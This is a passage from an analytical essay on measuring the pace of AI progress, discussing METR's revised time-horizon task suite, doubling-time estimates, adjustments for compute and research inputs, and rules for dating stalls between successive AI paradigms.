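In January 2026, METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with the current 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed the software it uses to run the tests. METR then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured, and the doubling times changed as follows.

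| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Since 2023, horizons have grown about 4.6-fold per year on the old suite and 6.9-fold on the new one. If the test had required a doubling at least every 150 days, AI progress would have failed on the old suite and passed on the new one.

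The line since 2019 does not show this change. METR did not re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it joined their old estimates to the new ones for later models. The new estimates were 35% and 57% lower for two versions of GPT-4, but 55% higher for GPT-5 and 11% higher for Claude Opus 4.5. Lower values in the middle and higher ones at the end left the average slope unchanged, although the points now fit a straight line slightly less well. METR discloses that it joined the estimates, but a reader who saw only the 196-day figure would think that the estimates had not changed.

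The difference in software explains little of the change. METR ran three models on the new tasks in both systems and got nearly the same horizons: 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it says is natural when tasks are added without rigid selection criteria.

The selection of models may also have contributed to the difference in growth rates, because the old and new trend lines since 2023 include overlapping but not identical sets. The first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which appear in both, are 5.7 doublings apart on the old suite and 6.5 on the new one. That is a difference of 13%, while the published growth rates differ by 26%. Two models are too few to be conclusive, but this discrepancy is a reason to use the same models when comparing two suites.

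METR points out that the new doubling time lies within the old one's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval shows how much the estimate could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

### Which choices change the slope

A metric can be wrong about every model and still give the right growth rate. If METR's human testers were all twice as slow as they should be, every model's time horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors are dangerous when they affect strong models differently from weak ones, because they then change the measured growth rate.

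METR tested several alternatives in March 2026, after fixing a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by making the curves too shallow. The fix lowered those horizons by up to 20%. Other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to a further 35% and raised some 80% horizons by as much as 100%. Using only private tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10% but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, a public set of five machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic, its developer, told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

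Near the edge of the task suite, better results can lower a model's fitted horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed the 50% line later.

Changing how horizons are measured could decide the result of a short test but matters less over a long trend. Suppose horizons double four times in 16 months. If another method lowers the last value by 40% and leaves the first unchanged, about 3.3 doublings remain, and the doubling time rises from 4 months to 4.9. Over ten doublings, the same change would raise it only to 4.3.

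This explains why *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found such stable doubling times. The November reanalysis treated the human times as uncertain instead of exact. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short and could change the slope.

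METR has a similar worry about its longest tasks. It measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, recent progress will look faster or slower than it was.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because the method ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. He finds that correcting this moves forecasts by no more than about a year, since it lowers the whole line but leaves its slope mostly unchanged.

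Changing the definition of the metric can greatly change the measured doubling time. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data but defines the horizon as the longest task length at which an AI is more reliable than the human testers. That horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. People also fail more often on longer tasks, which lowers the standard the AI has to meet. Both definitions are defensible, which is a good reason to fix one in advance.

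Nguyen and Fithian found a different distortion. Instead of assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, they estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, while elsewhere the relationship is close to a straight line. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

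Frontier models crossed a flat stretch, where difficulty rises little with task length, in the GPT-4 era, so horizons in those years may have grown faster than ability did. For a test that starts later, the main concern is how difficulty rises on tasks longer than the current ones. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should keep rising steadily. Even if models improved at a constant pace, another flat stretch would look like a burst of progress and a steep one like a stall. METR or anyone else could check each new suite for both by plotting difficulty against human time, as Nguyen and Fithian do.

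### Does the method produce the trend?

Some critics think that the exponential is built into METR's method. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, December 2025) pointed out that the frontier models of that year had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. The post also argued that the straight line on the logarithmic chart follows almost automatically from the logistic curve, and supported this by recovering the trend from each model's overall accuracy alone.

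A METR employee replied in the comments that the logistic curve doesn't cause the exponential trend, because other curves, including a deliberately silly one, also produce it. The trend appears because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length, and models' raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter estimated each horizon using only tasks of similar length, without assuming an overall curve, and got a similar trend with wider error bars.

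That answers the complaint about the curve, but the critics are still partly right. If the task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, every gain of a few percentage points in raw score multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on the original suite and GPT-5 about 70%, and that five-point difference roughly doubled the horizon. As a commenter on *How to game the METR plot* put it, the suspicious step is choosing a logarithmic scale for task length. Plotting the raw scores from the same data would show steady, linear improvement.

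The method turns linear progress in scores into exponential progress in horizons, but it doesn't make the scores rise. METR uses a model's release date only to place it on the chart, as Nguyen and Fithian note, so the line would go flat if new models stopped solving more tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them to human time. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's horizons, so the steady rise doesn't depend on the conversion either.

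The original post's author came to think that the logistic curve didn't matter, and guessed that several months without progress in models would have broken the trend. That criterion is enough to test the stacked S-curve thesis, because the thesis predicts short stalls and the time horizon can show a long one whether or not "exponential" is the best word for the growth before it.

### A rule for replacing a worn-out metric

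Any test that runs for years will probably outlast its metric. METR's current suite is already too easy for the best models, so a test that starts in late 2026 should use the ECI or wait for a suite with longer tasks. Even then, the parties need to agree in advance on when and how to switch metrics, because whoever is losing will have a reason to look for flaws in the old one.

The decision to switch should depend on a numerical threshold. For time horizons, the switch could happen when a frontier model's 95% interval first extends past the longest task in the suite. No task in the current suite is longer than 30 hours. Opus 4.5 did not meet the condition because its interval ended at about 12 hours, but Opus 4.6 did, with an interval that extended to 66 hours.

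Once the trigger is met, the organisation that runs the metric should score the same models on both versions. The parties set the requirements for this overlap beforehand. A sensible minimum might be eight models that set records when they came out, together span at least four doublings, and lie within the old version's reliable range. Someone has to preserve access to these models, because companies may withdraw them. METR couldn't re-run some older models for this reason.

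Models scored on both versions show how to convert the required slope from the old version to the new one. If those models span 5.7 doublings on the old version and 6.5 on the new one, a required doubling time of 200 days becomes roughly 175 days. If leaving out one or two models changes that figure a lot, the overlap is too noisy to use, and the test should end at the switch without a verdict.

After the switch, the parties calculate growth separately within each version. Verdicts already reached on the old version stand, and a stall that began before the switch keeps its start date. The same rule works for the ECI, using points instead of doublings, if Epoch's old version stays available.

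Corrections need a separate rule. A correction that brings the calculation into line with the method already described, such as METR's March 2026 fix of a curve-fitting mistake, should apply to every model, past and present. A better curve, a new set of tasks or a different definition of success is a new version of the metric and has to go through the overlap first.

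## Setting the required slope

A reasonable required slope depends on how much progress each paradigm adds and how often a new one arrives.

### The growth rate of a stack

Suppose each paradigm multiplies the metric by G before it levels off, and a new paradigm arrives every T months. After n paradigms, nT months have passed and the metric has grown by a factor of Gⁿ. Each paradigm contributes ln G / ln 2 doublings, so the long-run doubling time is

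T × ln 2 / ln G

| Gain per paradigm (G) | Months between paradigms (T) | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 36 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 24 | 12.0 |
| 3.2 | 12 | 7.2 |

For the slope to stay constant, each new paradigm must bring as large a gain as the last, without a longer wait. A smaller gain can maintain the slope only if the wait shrinks too, as in the last row. Otherwise growth slows even if every successor arrives on time. If new paradigms arrive every 24 months but each gain is a fifth smaller than the last (10-fold, then 8-fold, then 6.4-fold), the doubling time rises from 7.2 months to 14 by the sixth paradigm.

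The ECI is measured in points, so paradigms that add P points each and arrive every T months raise it by 12P/T points per year.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate how much each paradigm must contribute to sustain a required slope. METR's doubling time is 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. At those rates, a paradigm that has to last two years must multiply the time horizon by about 13, 48 or 300, respectively. Two people who both say that new paradigms will "keep up the trend" may therefore disagree more than twentyfold about how much the next one must increase the time horizon.

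### Which past period sets the slope

Epoch AI's data raise the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, fits a single line through the record-setting models that rises by 0.55 of the index's original units per year. But the best-fitting line with one bend rises by 0.352 units per year up to April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards.

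A baseline that starts just after a new paradigm arrives will probably be too steep. If each tenfold gain for the stack in the table's first row came entirely in the first of its two years, the metric would double every 3.6 months for a year and then stay flat for a year. A baseline measured over only the first year would require twice the slope that the stack can sustain.

Growth since 2024 may be a stretch of this kind. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 revision, puts it at about tenfold per year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. A company that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold twice without buying any chips. After that, its reinforcement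 learning compute can only grow as fast as its total compute.

Very short baselines give absurd results. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes what would follow if the jump to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview marked a new doubling time of one month. Seven doublings from 87 hours would give a time horizon of 11,136 hours by the end of 2026, or more than five years of full-time work. The post presents this as an unlikely hypothetical, but a careless choice of baseline could make a one-month doubling time the required slope.

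A long baseline, by contrast, can make the test too easy. If the required slope is the slope since 2019, growth could fall by more than half from its pace since 2024 and still meet the requirement.

The claim is about progress across handovers from one paradigm to the next, so the baseline should include at least one handover. For a test that starts in late 2026, METR's trend since 2023 is a reasonable choice because it covers both the last years in which pretraining was the leading paradigm and the rise of reasoning models. The 95% interval for its doubling time is 107 to 161 days. The baseline for a hindcast from early 2024 can't include the faster growth that came later.

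### How far growth may fall

The required slope should be lower than the baseline because the baseline is uncertain. A doubling time of 161 days gives a slope about 19% lower than a doubling time of 131 days, but is still within METR's interval. If the required slope were set at 90% of the baseline, the thesis could fail by chance.

If the floor is too low, the test is easy to pass and the result is uninformative. With a floor at a quarter of the baseline slope, time horizons would need to double only every 17 months, and even people who expect AI progress to slow sharply might predict that.

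Two thirds of the baseline slope is a sensible compromise. It corresponds to one doubling every 196 days, which is outside the interval and matches the trend since 2019. Growth below it would therefore be slower than in any of METR's three periods.

### Whether faster growth counts as a failure

A one-sided criterion sets only a minimum growth rate, while a two-sided criterion also sets a maximum. If the claim predicts a constant exponential, the test needs a maximum because faster growth would also prove the claim wrong. A minimum is enough if the claim is only that new paradigms will sustain progress.

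The choice would already have changed the result in 2024. The growth rate that Ho and colleagues measured after April of that year was 1.95 times the earlier one. With a permitted range from two thirds to one and a half times the baseline, the constant exponential would have failed and sustained progress would have passed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four metrics, and attributes it to reasoning models. The report compared how well several curves, including straight lines and ones that steepen over time, predicted data they had not been fitted to.

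The one-sided criterion fits the thesis better, because people who hold the thesis are answering those who expect a plateau. But if they use it, they can't cite the test as evidence that growth is exponential, since faster-than-exponential growth would also pass.

Faster growth can also hide a later stall. Suppose the required doubling time is 196 days and time horizons double every 89 days for a year. They end the year 2.2 doublings above the required line. If progress then stopped, the line would take more than 14 months to catch up. A test that checks whether the metric is above the line would record no failure during that time.

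The remedy is to measure the slope over a recent window, such as the last twelve months, so that neither earlier gains nor earlier stalls affect the result. After a stall, progress only has to return to the required slope and doesn't have to make up for the missed gains.

### How long a failure takes to see

A slowdown is visible only when it is larger than the measurement error. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729, so the true value could be about 2.3 times the estimate. If progress stops, the stall is clear once the old trend line rises to more than 2.3 times the latest measurement. That takes log₂ 2.3 = 1.2 doublings, or 157 days at the baseline rate.

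If growth only slows down, the shortfall builds up more slowly. With a baseline doubling time D, an upper error factor E and a share s of the old growth rate remaining, the time until the slowdown leaves the error band is

D × log₂ E / (1 − s)

The table uses a baseline of 131 days. The last column is for an error factor of 5.5, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Growth after the change | Months to detect, error factor 2.3 | Months to detect, error factor 5.5 |
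|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 10.6 |
| Half the old rate | 10.3 | 21 |
| Two thirds | 15.5 | 32 |
| Four fifths | 26 | 53 |

Even with the smaller error, a one-year test can detect a complete stall or a halving but will probably miss a drop to two thirds. With the larger error, a year is barely long enough to detect a complete stall. These times also leave out uncertainty in the baseline. If the true doubling time is between 107 and 161 days, a complete stall takes between 4.2 and 6.4 months to detect.

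Infrequent releases add to the delay, because progress can be measured only when a new model comes out. If METR measures a new leading model every four months, a stall that would otherwise become clear after five months may not be detected until the next measurement, as late as month nine. Waiting for a second company's model to confirm the result takes longer still, but it is wise because one disappointing release may reflect a problem at that company alone.

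A stall can be detected sooner when models share errors, because shared errors largely cancel out in the ratio between an old model's time horizon and a new one's. If both models' errors are equally large on a logarithmic scale, the error in the ratio is √(2(1 − ρ)) times the error for one model, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. A complete stall takes 7.3 months to detect if the errors are uncorrelated, 5.2 months (the figure in the table) if the correlation is 0.5, and 3.3 months if it is 0.8.

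Shared errors don't average out, so measuring five models that all seem stuck gives much less certainty about their true level than five independent measurements would.

Detecting an acceleration sooner means accepting more false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark results in which the growth of AI capabilities suddenly doubled, then tested how soon they could detect the change by fitting a bent line to the data. With moderate noise, the method needed two to three months. When they raised the noise from half the usual level to four times that level, detection took about four times as long. In simulations with no change in growth, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

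If one in five periods contained a slowdown, a method that caught every slowdown but had the same false-alarm rate would be right in only about two in five of its alarms. Slowdowns are also harder to detect on this scale than speedups by the same factor, because halving a slope of 0.55 units per year changes it by only 0.275, while doubling it changes it by 0.55. An early alarm is a good reason to collect more measurements, but the verdict should wait until the shortfall exceeds the error.

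### Growth that more resources pay for

AI progress depends on inputs such as chips, electricity, data and researchers, and companies have been adding more of them every year. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that keeping progress at the same pace takes exponentially more resources. If he is right, a steady slope doesn't show that each new method is as good as the last, because companies may be using more resources to make up for weaker methods.

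To estimate how much of the rise came from compute, Ho and colleagues described a model's capability as

C = k × ln F + b

where F is the number of calculations used to train the model, k is what extra training compute adds and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got 0.168 on average. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.3 units per year.

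At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The raw slope was 0.55, so better algorithms account for slightly more than half of it. The rest corresponds to growth in training compute of about 4.5-fold per year. Under Ho and colleagues' rough conversion from their scale to METR's, time horizons would double about every 4 months with both sources of growth and every 7.5 months with better algorithms alone.

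The estimate is very uncertain. Across the three families, the yearly gain in efficiency ranges from none to fiftyfold, and the slope at fixed compute from 0.1 to 0.5 units. The slower end of that range would mean a doubling time of almost two years.

Anthropic's own account gives algorithms an even larger role. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that "most" leaves room for the biggest models to have used more, so the largest training runs may still have grown.

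Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because companies use compute both to train the models they release and to run the experiments that produce better algorithms. An adjustment that covers only the final training run would treat progress from more experiments as if it required no extra compute.

The same applies to any single stage of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan's data show that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan uses these scores to illustrate what reinforcement learning can add. If the parties counted only pretraining compute, they would miss whatever compute the company spent on reinforcement learning.

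### What looks like better algorithms

Some of the measured efficiency gain also depends on inputs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two effects multiply, the total is only about 1.9-fold per year, far below Ho and colleagues' sixfold. The experiment left out reinforcement learning and unpublished methods, which may explain part of the difference. The result suggests that spending on data should be counted as an input.

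Scale may explain some of the rest, because certain algorithms help more when a company trains larger models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, and last year's algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. At last year's scale of 10²⁵ calculations, the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the new ones, a gain of only 2.5 times. The 3.3 figure is higher because it includes the effect of the larger training run. Davidson expects this bias to be small if companies measure their progress every few months.

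### Research effort

Economists often compare the growth of a technology with the growth of the effort behind it. Davidson uses the ratio

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If efficiency quadruples each year while research inputs double, r is 2. If inputs later have to quadruple each year to sustain that growth, r falls to 1. The slope is the same, but each doubling of inputs now produces one doubling of efficiency instead of two.

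Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, and that this probably outpaces the growth in research effort. It measured effort by counting human researchers, which no longer works well because AI now does part of the research. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that each researcher's output had more than doubled, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Colleagues of his at METR disagree with his assumptions.

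A dispute about Anthropic's recent progress shows how much the choice of inputs matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed 80% of it to help from AI.

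Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Counting that compute reduces AI's share to less than half. He uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

where labour includes work done by AI. With research compute fixed, doubling the pace takes 3.5 times as much labour. If research compute doubles too, twice the labour is enough.

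Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes instead that labour growth has accelerated and compute growth has not. Anthropic could settle this disagreement by publishing how much compute its researchers used over time. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a start, since it includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute.

The parties also have to decide whether to count work done by AI as an input. If they subtract it, they remove one of the mechanisms the thesis relies on, since Kurzweil argued that each generation of tools helps to build the next. The fairer rule is to count the money, compute and human staff that go into research, including the compute that runs the AI researchers, but not the extra work that AI gets out of those resources.

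### The cost of running the models

An AI agent can also do better because its developer spends more on each attempt. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, discusses whether costlier runs explain the trend. Suppose a model has a time horizon of four hours when each attempt can cost up to $10, and eight hours when the limit is $100. If its successor also reaches eight hours at $100, a chart that compares the old model at $10 with the new one at $100 will show a doubling that comes entirely from the higher spending.

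The simplest protection is a spending limit for each task, such as a fixed share of what a person would earn for the same work. The limit should be in dollars, because cheaper computation is a real improvement. Forethought cites an informal estimate that the amount of text a dollar buys from models of equal performance has doubled about every 3.6 months since late 2021. At that rate, a fixed limit pays for about ten times as much text each year. Part of the fall in price comes from better chips and lower profit margins rather than new methods.

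### Two readings of the slope

A test should therefore report two slopes. The raw slope is the metric's growth within the spending limit per task. The adjusted slope estimates what that growth would have been if inputs had grown only as fast as in the baseline period.

For training compute, the formula of Ho and colleagues gives

adjusted slope = raw slope − k × (g − g₀)

where g is the current yearly growth in ln F and g₀ is its growth in the baseline period. Suppose the raw slope stays at 0.55 units per year but training compute starts to grow tenfold per year instead of 4.5-fold. The adjusted slope is then 0.42, about three quarters of the baseline. It would fall below two thirds only if compute grew more than about 13-fold per year.

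This is more reliable than estimating progress at fixed compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the correction is zero whatever k is. Even in the tenfold example, the adjusted slope is between 0.39 and 0.45 for the values of k from the three Llama families.

Research inputs need a second check. The parties can calculate r for the baseline and for the test period, with the same definition of inputs, and fail the adjusted reading if r drops below two thirds of its old value. The two readings can then differ in informative ways:

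| Raw reading | Adjusted reading | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Progress held up without faster growth in inputs |
| Pass | Fail | Progress held up only because inputs grew faster |
| Fail | Pass | Progress slowed because inputs grew more slowly |
| Fail | Fail | Progress slowed by more than the inputs explain |

The raw reading shows whether AI progress kept its pace, which is what matters to someone planning for more capable systems. The adjusted reading is a better test of whether new paradigms are responsible. In the second row, progress kept its pace, as a believer would have forecast, but the new paradigms alone didn't sustain it. In the third row, progress fell short of that forecast, though the new paradigms may have been as good as earlier ones.

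Poor data on inputs are the main obstacle. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its assessment, and Kaplan says public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Overestimating compute by a constant factor doesn't affect its growth rate. But if that factor has increased over time, compute appears to grow faster than it does, and the adjusted slope comes out too low. The parties should name the source for each input before the test starts. If a source stops publishing, or its error is large enough to change the verdict, the adjusted reading is undecided and only the raw one counts.

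## Defining a new paradigm and setting the longest permitted gap

A rising metric tests the stacked S-curve thesis only after a paradigm has stalled, because until then a single long-lasting method would produce the same curve. Alexander argues in his Astral Codex Ten essay on new paradigms that large language models still improve with scale. If he is right, much of AI's recent growth shows how far one method can go, so it is little help in predicting how soon the next one will arrive.

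A successor can also take over before its predecessor levels off, so the metric never dips. To count this as a successful handover, someone would have to show that the old method would have stalled, for example by using it to train larger models and finding that their scores barely improve. Companies have little reason to pay for that experiment. In practice, the thesis could be proved wrong only when the metric stalls.

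### How to recognise a paradigm

The simplest way to define a new paradigm is to list landmark discoveries. Alexander lists neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010 and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. He adds training on human feedback in 2022, which led to chatbots, and test-time compute in 2024, which lets a model do more computation before it answers.

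The waits between these landmarks since 1967 are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. Their average is 14 years and their median is six, so the two give very different estimates of the next wait. The dates are also debatable. Alexander himself says that five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, its first commercial success. The later landmarks did not replace the transformer, since chatbots and reasoning models still use it. Readers could therefore disagree about whether the transformer paradigm ended in 2022 or is still going.

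Lists of this kind can also be circular. If people call something a new paradigm only once it has won, every new paradigm wins by definition. *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (Sood and Tellis, 2005) traced the common belief that a new technology starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead to scattered evidence and "some circular definitions". A new technology can overtake the old one more than once. According to *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), LCD monitors overtook cathode-ray monitors in screen resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years and took the lead for good in 2001.

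A more rigorous way to look for a separate source of gains is ablation, which means removing one component of a system and measuring how much worse the system performs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformer language models with and without several well-known innovations, and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the transformer itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate reductions gives 21.7.

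They then compared transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the trend gave 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023. Because the gains multiply, they compared them on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the switch to transformers contributed 72% of the total, and Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, contributed another 16%. By this method, those eleven years contain one large paradigm change and perhaps a second, smaller one.

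A single discovery could explain smooth growth. Training compute for notable models grew about fourfold per year, and the transformer's advantage grew with it, so the transformer could produce new gains every year without a series of successors.

The 352-fold figure is much less certain than the small-scale results. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2023, and better settings for the LSTMs might have narrowed the gap between them and the transformers. The experiments also left out reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether reasoning models are a separate paradigm.

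Another problem with basing a test on ablation is that the measured rate of progress depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network at a time. The efficiency of these models grew by 63% per year relative to LSTMs, but did not grow relative to ordinary transformers, because they were always twice as efficient.

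A successor may also be hard to spot early, because an innovation that matters enormously at large scale can look minor in a small experiment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a deliberately extreme model in which better algorithms raise capabilities only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, a company could have the right method for years before the metric moved. A discovery's date is therefore a poor marker of the end of a gap.

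The last option is to use the metric alone. A gap starts when growth falls below the required slope and ends when growth returns to it, whatever methods are involved. The test can then begin without agreement on what a paradigm is. The drawback is that growth may recover because companies spend more on the old method, and the adjusted slope can show this only if data on inputs are good.

The metric should determine whether the gap counts as closed in time, and ablation can then help explain why. If growth would have returned to the required slope without the supposed successor, the recovery does not support the thesis.

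### When a gap starts and ends

A slope measured over the last twelve months can help detect a stall, but it is a poor guide to when the stall began and ended. Suppose the required slope is two thirds of the baseline, and growth stops for nine months before resuming at its old rate. The twelve-month slope doesn't fall below the requirement until four months into the stall, and it doesn't recover until eight months after growth resumes, so the nine-month gap looks like thirteen months. If the stall lasts four months or less, the slope never falls below the requirement.

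Once the twelve-month slope has fallen too low, the parties should therefore date the gap from the record-setting models:

- *Start:* the release date of the last record that improved on the previous one at the required slope or faster.
- *End:* the release date of the next record that begins at least six months of growth at the required slope, measured from the level at which progress had stalled.
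- *Length:* the time between these dates, minus the usual interval between records.

Measuring from the stalled level lets a single large jump count towards the recovery. The six-month condition stops one exceptional model from ending a gap if nothing follows it. Some time always passes between records, so the gap excludes the normal interval. If a new record normally arrives every four months, two records thirteen months apart contain a gap of nine months.

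One lucky or unlucky measurement can shift the date at either end of the gap. If moving a date by one record would change the verdict, the case should count as undecided. With records every four months and a limit of nine months, only gaps shorter than about five months or longer than about thirteen would give a clear verdict.

The metric's measurement error matters even more. If the error is as large as it is for Claude Opus 4.6, confirming a complete stall takes more than ten months, so a nine-month limit could expire before anyone could show that a gap had begun. The parties would have to wait for better measurements and then count back to when the gap actually began.

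### How long a gap may last

The limit should follow from how much of the old growth rate the thesis promises to keep. Suppose each paradigm gives L months of growth at the baseline slope, followed by a gap of g months with no growth. Growth then takes up L months out of every L + g, so the average slope is L / (L + g) of the baseline. If the average has to be at least a share q of the baseline,

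L / (L + g) ≥ q

and solving for g gives

g ≤ L(1/q − 1)

If growth phases last 36 months and progress must keep 80% of its slope, the gap may last at most 36 × 0.25 = 9 months. The table shows the limit for other values.

| Growth phase (L) | 90% kept | 80% kept | Two thirds kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2.7 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 36 months | 4 months | 9 months | 18 months |
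| 60 months | 6.7 months | 15 months | 30 months |

Believers have a reason to argue for a large L because it allows a longer gap. Alexander's landmarks since 2010 are 7, 5 and 2 years apart, so 36 months is toward the short end of that range. The choice of q depends on what the thesis means. Someone who says that progress will "stay exponential" at about the old rate can hardly object to 80%. A q of two thirds would allow a year and a half without progress after every three years of growth.

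The share q is separate from the required slope, which sets how fast the metric must grow when it is not in a gap. If the metric grows at two thirds of the baseline rate under each new paradigm, and each growth phase ends in the longest permitted gap, its average growth rate falls to 53% of the baseline (0.8 × 2/3). This is the slowest long-run growth that could meet both conditions, and the parties should check that they would still count it as a success.

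Growth may slow down during a gap without stopping. If a share s of the old growth rate remains, the limit becomes

g ≤ L(1 − q) / (q − s)

If progress continued at half the old rate, the gap could last 24 months, with L at 36 months and q at 0.8. Applying the nine-month limit to every slowdown would make the test simpler, but stricter than the promise to keep 80% of the slope requires.

The parties also need to say whether the limit applies to each gap or to the average. Three growth phases of 36 months each, with gaps of zero, zero and 27 months, keep exactly 80% of the slope, but the last gap is three times the limit. A limit on each gap is the better choice because people usually make the claim in response to someone who worries about the next stall, and a good average over a decade does little to address that worry.

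### Returning to the slope or to the old line

The test requires only a return to the old slope, so progress can pass it and still stay behind the old trend line. If time horizons had been doubling every 131 days and then stayed flat for nine months, they would be about two doublings behind, or 4.3 times shorter than the old line predicted. If they then resumed doubling every 131 days, they would stay 4.3 times shorter. Getting back to the line within the next 36 months would require doubling every 105 days, which is 25% faster growth.

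The difference matters to anyone who uses the trend to predict dates. Each nine-month gap delays every later milestone by nine months, so four such gaps would add a three-year delay even if the thesis passed the test every time.

### Why the waiting-time rule sets no deadline

Alexander also offers a general rule for how long people may have to wait for the next breakthrough. It is Lindy's law again, this time applied to discoveries. If the last comparable breakthrough happened a years ago, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

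a / (a + t)

The transformer was nine years old when he wrote in 2026. The chance of waiting more than three further years for something as important was therefore 9/12, leaving a 25% chance of it arriving within three years. The table gives the waits for different starting points.

| Counting from | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time compute (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |
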